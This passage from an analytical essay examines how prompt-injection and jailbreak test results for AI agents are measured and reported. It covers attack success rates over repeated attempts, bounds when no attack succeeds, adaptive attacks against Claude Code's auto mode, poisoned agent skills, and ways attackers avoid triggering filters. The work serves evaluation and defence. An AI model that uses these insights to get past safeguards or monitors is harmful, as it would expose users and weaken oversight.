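The formula overestimates the true figure every time, and the gap is largest for the retrained model. One likely reason is that successes cluster in some tasks. Suppose attacks succeed on 8% of attempts in 5% of tasks and never succeed in the rest. The average is still 0.4% per attempt, but after 52 attempts on each task an attacker has broken only about 4.9% of tasks, because repeated attempts on the others always fail. For a given average, differences between tasks always make the true figure lower than the formula's.

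The other reason is the reported success rate of 0.4% per attempt. The attackers broke 31 of the 265 tasks in about 13,900 attempts. Counting one success per broken task gives a pooled rate of 0.22%, roughly half the reported rate. The reported rate may be an average of each task's own rate, which gives a lot of weight to tasks broken quickly, or it may count several successes on the same task. With 0.22% the formula gives 11.0%, close to the measured 11.7%. This agreement proves little, because the pooled rate is the measured 11.7% divided by the average number of attempts per task, and the formula roughly multiplies it by that number again.

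Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, allow a harsher check because they give prompt injection results for larger numbers of attempts. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat (for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen), and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026, for the two newest models).

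| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | By the formula | As measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula is tolerably accurate over 10 or 15 attempts, but over 100 it predicts near-certain failure for a model that resisted attack in more than a third of cases.

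It can also underestimate attackers who learn from their failures, as they did in the contests that Jain and colleagues ran. The first-round success rate there was almost zero, and nobody could have predicted the later successes from it. To make a claim about 100 attempts, a tester should let the attacker make 100 attempts.

### What zero successes prove

The rule that $n$ failed attempts leave a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ comes from finding the success rate at which $n$ failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

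$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 720 independent attempts, this bound is about 0.4%. But the tester may have run 72 scenarios ten times each. If an attack that fails once in a scenario tends to keep failing there, the repeats add little information. Counting only the scenarios as independent gives a bound of about 4%.

The 0.4% bound applies to the average success rate on the same 72 scenarios, even if some of them are easier than others. The 4% bound applies to new scenarios from the same source, and it is higher because the tester has sampled only 72 scenarios from that source. A company's users will run into new scenarios, so the company usually needs the 4% bound.

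*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) is a good example of how to report a zero. None of its 20 injections at each position in a task worked on Claude Haiku, and the paper prints a 95% interval of 0% to 16.1% beside each zero. (Its method gives a slightly wider interval than the formula above.)

Zero successes may also mean that the attack never reached the model. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested coding agents with poisoned "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. In many apparent failures, the agent never opened the poisoned file. Counting only the runs in which the agent opened it raised the success rate by up to 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. If an agent reads the planted text in only half of 720 runs, the tester has 360 attempts and should calculate the bound from those.

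A test in which no attack succeeds also can't show what a particular safeguard contributes. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 took no unauthorised action in 288 episodes covering 24 tasks. The upper bound on its rate of unauthorised actions is about 1% if the episodes are independent, or about 12% if only the tasks are. The model never proposed a harmful action even when unprotected, so the paper draws no conclusion about how well its protective layer works.

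The number of weaknesses found also depends on the search method. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave several methods the same query budget against GPT-OSS-20B. Their own search found 47 weaknesses, an existing automated attack found 23, fixed templates found 18 and manual testing by experts found 12. Developers of a new method have an incentive to make it look good, but even the results of the other three methods differ by about a factor of two. A tester using a weaker method might have found no weaknesses and reported a bound close to zero.

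All of these bounds hold only for the attack distribution that the tester used.

### The Claude Code test

In the *auto mode* of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a guardrail classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one, and other detectors scan what the agent reads for injections. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in this mode. But *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that an attack built for this system had success rates of 60% to 80% on a small sample.

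Both results can be right. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. But the attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so for Opus 5 this was a static test. Rehberger, a security researcher who attacked later, worked directly against the system he was trying to break.

Rehberger's sample is small. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports successful attacks in three of five, three of five and four of five runs. The 95% interval for three of five runs from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is far too high to call that attack a negligible risk, so five runs were enough to show that a working attack existed. They can't show how many others exist or how long a typical attacker would need to find one. Rehberger warns against reading his figures as a general success rate.

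Anthropic's zero is also weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because the attacks rarely succeeded even without it. Without auto mode, they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the three models tested. The comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on.

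*IterInject* (2026), an earlier experiment with Claude Code, found a similar contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks under one set of conditions. A fixed attack fully achieved one of nine goals, and an attacker who revised the attack after each response achieved five. None of those five was among the most serious goals, which involved lasting changes to files. Nine goals are too few for a precise estimate, but the adaptive attack did better, as in nearly every adaptive test described so far.

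### What changes in deployment

The figures in *Fair ASR* (2026) suggest how much account bans would hinder an attacker. The paper compares jailbreaks under the same budget of calls and counts the calls that the provider's filter blocks. One jailbreak reached a 46% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 1,580 calls, and the filter blocked about 640 of them. A provider that suspended accounts after 20 blocked calls would have interrupted this attacker some 30 times. A simpler version of the jailbreak reached 57%, and the filter blocked only about 180 of its calls. So account bans slow attackers down, but they also reward attackers who learn to avoid triggering the filter.

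Bans are much less useful against prompt injection, because an attacker can practise on their own account. Claude Code has a limit on the victim's side, where it goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. But user approval offers little reassurance. When Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session with one clearly dangerous request, they caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

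Monitoring can catch attackers whom the first layers miss. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes three layers for GPT-6 Astra: the model's own refusals, classifiers around it, and offline detection that lets the company act against abusive users. OpenAI also treats accounts it considers higher risk more conservatively. Offline detection can end a long campaign, but it comes too late to prevent the first file from being stolen. It may also produce too many false alarms. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless documents. It will raise about 53 false alarms for each injection it catches, and the staff who read them will soon start to skim.

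A developer can also patch a deployed defence, and a test of a frozen version doesn't account for this. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode's classifier, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

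A deployed product has many attackers. The 265 tasks in the IH-Challenge red-teaming covered only 19 types, so each "task" was apparently one person's attempt at one type, with about 14 people per type. If each person had an independent 11.7% chance of success, at least one of the 14 would succeed about 82% of the time. Successes probably clustered, which would lower that figure, and all 31 could have fallen in as few as three types. A company that wants to keep a PIN secret needs to know the chance that at least one attacker succeeds, because a single leak would expose the PIN.

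Attackers also copy one another. Once somebody publishes an attack that works 60% of the time, others can use it until the developer fixes the weakness, and the average success rate over 72 scenarios doesn't matter to them.

Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed to get secrets out of an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. He takes this as a sign that developers' training has made injections much harder. He still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, and the arithmetic supports this advice. After 6,000 independent failures, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.05%, and at that rate another 6,000 attempts would succeed three times on average.

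Finally, users will tolerate only so many wrong refusals. The formula for repeated attempts applies to these too. An agent that takes 200 harmless actions a day behind a guardrail with a 1% false-positive rate has an 87% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once each day. At a 0.05% rate, the chance is under 10%. A developer who gets complaints will probably loosen the threshold, and the attack success rate measured at the old threshold will then no longer apply to the deployed product.

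Some developers accept false positives when screening for the most dangerous kinds of request. Anthropic expects to block legitimate penetration testing and similar security work on Claude Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to known users. This makes sense where a developer can't tell a hired tester from a criminal by the text of a request, but it means the guardrail's false positives mostly affect people who defend computer systems.

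### How developers and official evaluators report their tests

The 2026 system cards are most useful where they report results for different conditions separately, because a single average would hide the differences between them. The Opus 4.6 card, as VentureBeat describes it, breaks its results down by where the model works, how many attempts the attacker gets and which safeguards are on. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

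For Opus 5, the card gives the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt and within 15 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 has a large lead on this benchmark, but it would also lead against determined attackers only if the attacks were about equally well suited to each model.

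The same card reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on, and a 3.7% success rate without them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has a hopeful headline, but the upper bound on the success rate with safeguards is about 2.3%, counting each scenario once. Configuration also matters for jailbreaks. Anthropic found that safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with bare API access. A company that builds on the API therefore can't assume it will get the website's results.

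OpenAI's main figure for GPT-6 Astra is its refusal rate on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, which OpenAI reports as 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement in the model's own refusals, before classifiers and account checks. It isn't comparable with Anthropic's percentages, which concern another type of attack. Astra also failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, and an attacker who could make ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

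In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI makes the wider claim that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol", including over longer interactions. OpenAI bases this on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing, followed by fixes. To predict from this how well Astra will resist attacks in deployment, a reader would need to know whether the external testers wrote their attacks for Astra, what they knew about its safeguards, how many attempts they had, and whether anyone searched for attacks again after the last fix.

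Official evaluators also run tests of very different strength, so a reader who sees only "tested by a government institute" can't tell how strong the test was. UK AISI's *CodeIPI*, a prompt injection test for coding agents in the UK government's public evaluation library, uses a fixed set of 35 samples with injections and 10 without. Anyone can easily rerun it and compare models, but it doesn't adapt its attacks to each model. The reported false-positive rate is zero for every model, but it is based on only the 10 samples without injections, so the true rate could be as high as about 26%. The 2025 CAISI exercise was closer to a real attack because staff wrote new attacks for one agent.

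### A reporting template

Most of these difficulties would disappear if every result were reported with about ten facts. The right-hand column of the template gives these facts for the Claude Code test, based on what Anthropic published.

| What to report | Example: the Claude Code test |
|---|---|
| System, version and settings | Claude Opus 5, high effort, Claude Code 2.1.205, auto mode on |
| Who tested and who paid | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic |
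| Whether the attacker adapted to this system | No, to Claude Opus 4.7 |
| What the attacker knew, including any training data | Not reported |
| Attempts per task, counting blocked ones | 10 runs per scenario |
| What counted as success | An action that could irreversibly harm the user, such as data theft |
| Runs in which the model met the attack | Not reported |
| Result per attempt and per task | 0 of 720 runs, 0 of 72 scenarios |
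| 95% upper bound | 0.4% on these scenarios, 4% on new ones like them |
| False-positive rate at the same settings | Not reported |
| Safeguards left out | Those in Anthropic's own browser extension |

With the template filled in, it is fairly easy to correct an overstated claim. By wunderwuzzi's account, Boris Cherny of Anthropic posted that layered defences could reduce prompt injection on unseen attacks to approximately zero. The evidence supports this instead:

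*In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code with auto mode on. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, and no attempt succeeded. On new scenarios of the same kind, the success rate is probably below 4%. The attacks did not adapt to this system, so the test gives no estimate for an attacker who does, and one researcher has since built an attack that works.*

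The corrected version is longer and poorly suited to advertising, but customers can still learn from it that attacks made for an older model rarely work on the product, which is a point in its favour.

### When to test again

Test results for these products go out of date quickly. Anthropic's own post notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer a week earlier, which could change the comparison. Claude Code had gone from version 2.1.205 to 2.1.330 by the time of *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*. Nobody can repeat a full red-teaming exercise for every release, so a developer should decide in advance which events call for one:

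- **The defence changes.** This includes retraining, a new threshold, a new base model and edited instructions. A rerun of old attacks may do for a small change, but a retrained defence needs a fresh search.
- **The product moves somewhere new.** In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps, while stating that its published data covered only Claude Code. The gap between coding and screen use in the Opus 4.6 results shows why such a move needs its own test.
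- **The agent becomes more capable or gets more permissions.** *SkillHarm* warns that agents which get better at using skills may also carry out more of the attacks hidden in them. With new permissions, an old attack can do more damage at the same success rate.
- **Somebody publishes a working attack or a stronger method of finding one.** The developer should test variants as well as the published version.
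- **The pattern of blocked requests changes.** A sudden rise may mean that people are probing the defence. A sudden fall is worth a look too, since it may mean that they have found a way past it.
- **The training data becomes public or leaks.** Any result from attackers without the data then describes a situation that no longer exists.

After a leak, the developer should first establish what got out, including any labels, grading programs and category counts. Private test prompts stored in the same place can no longer be used as a test. A red team should then attack using the leaked material, on the same budget as the earlier team, and the developer should report both teams' results. A developer that plans to publish the data can do better by running this test before the release. If a developer has already tested against attackers who had the full dataset, it can keep its claim when the data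 leaks, provided the defence hasn't changed since.
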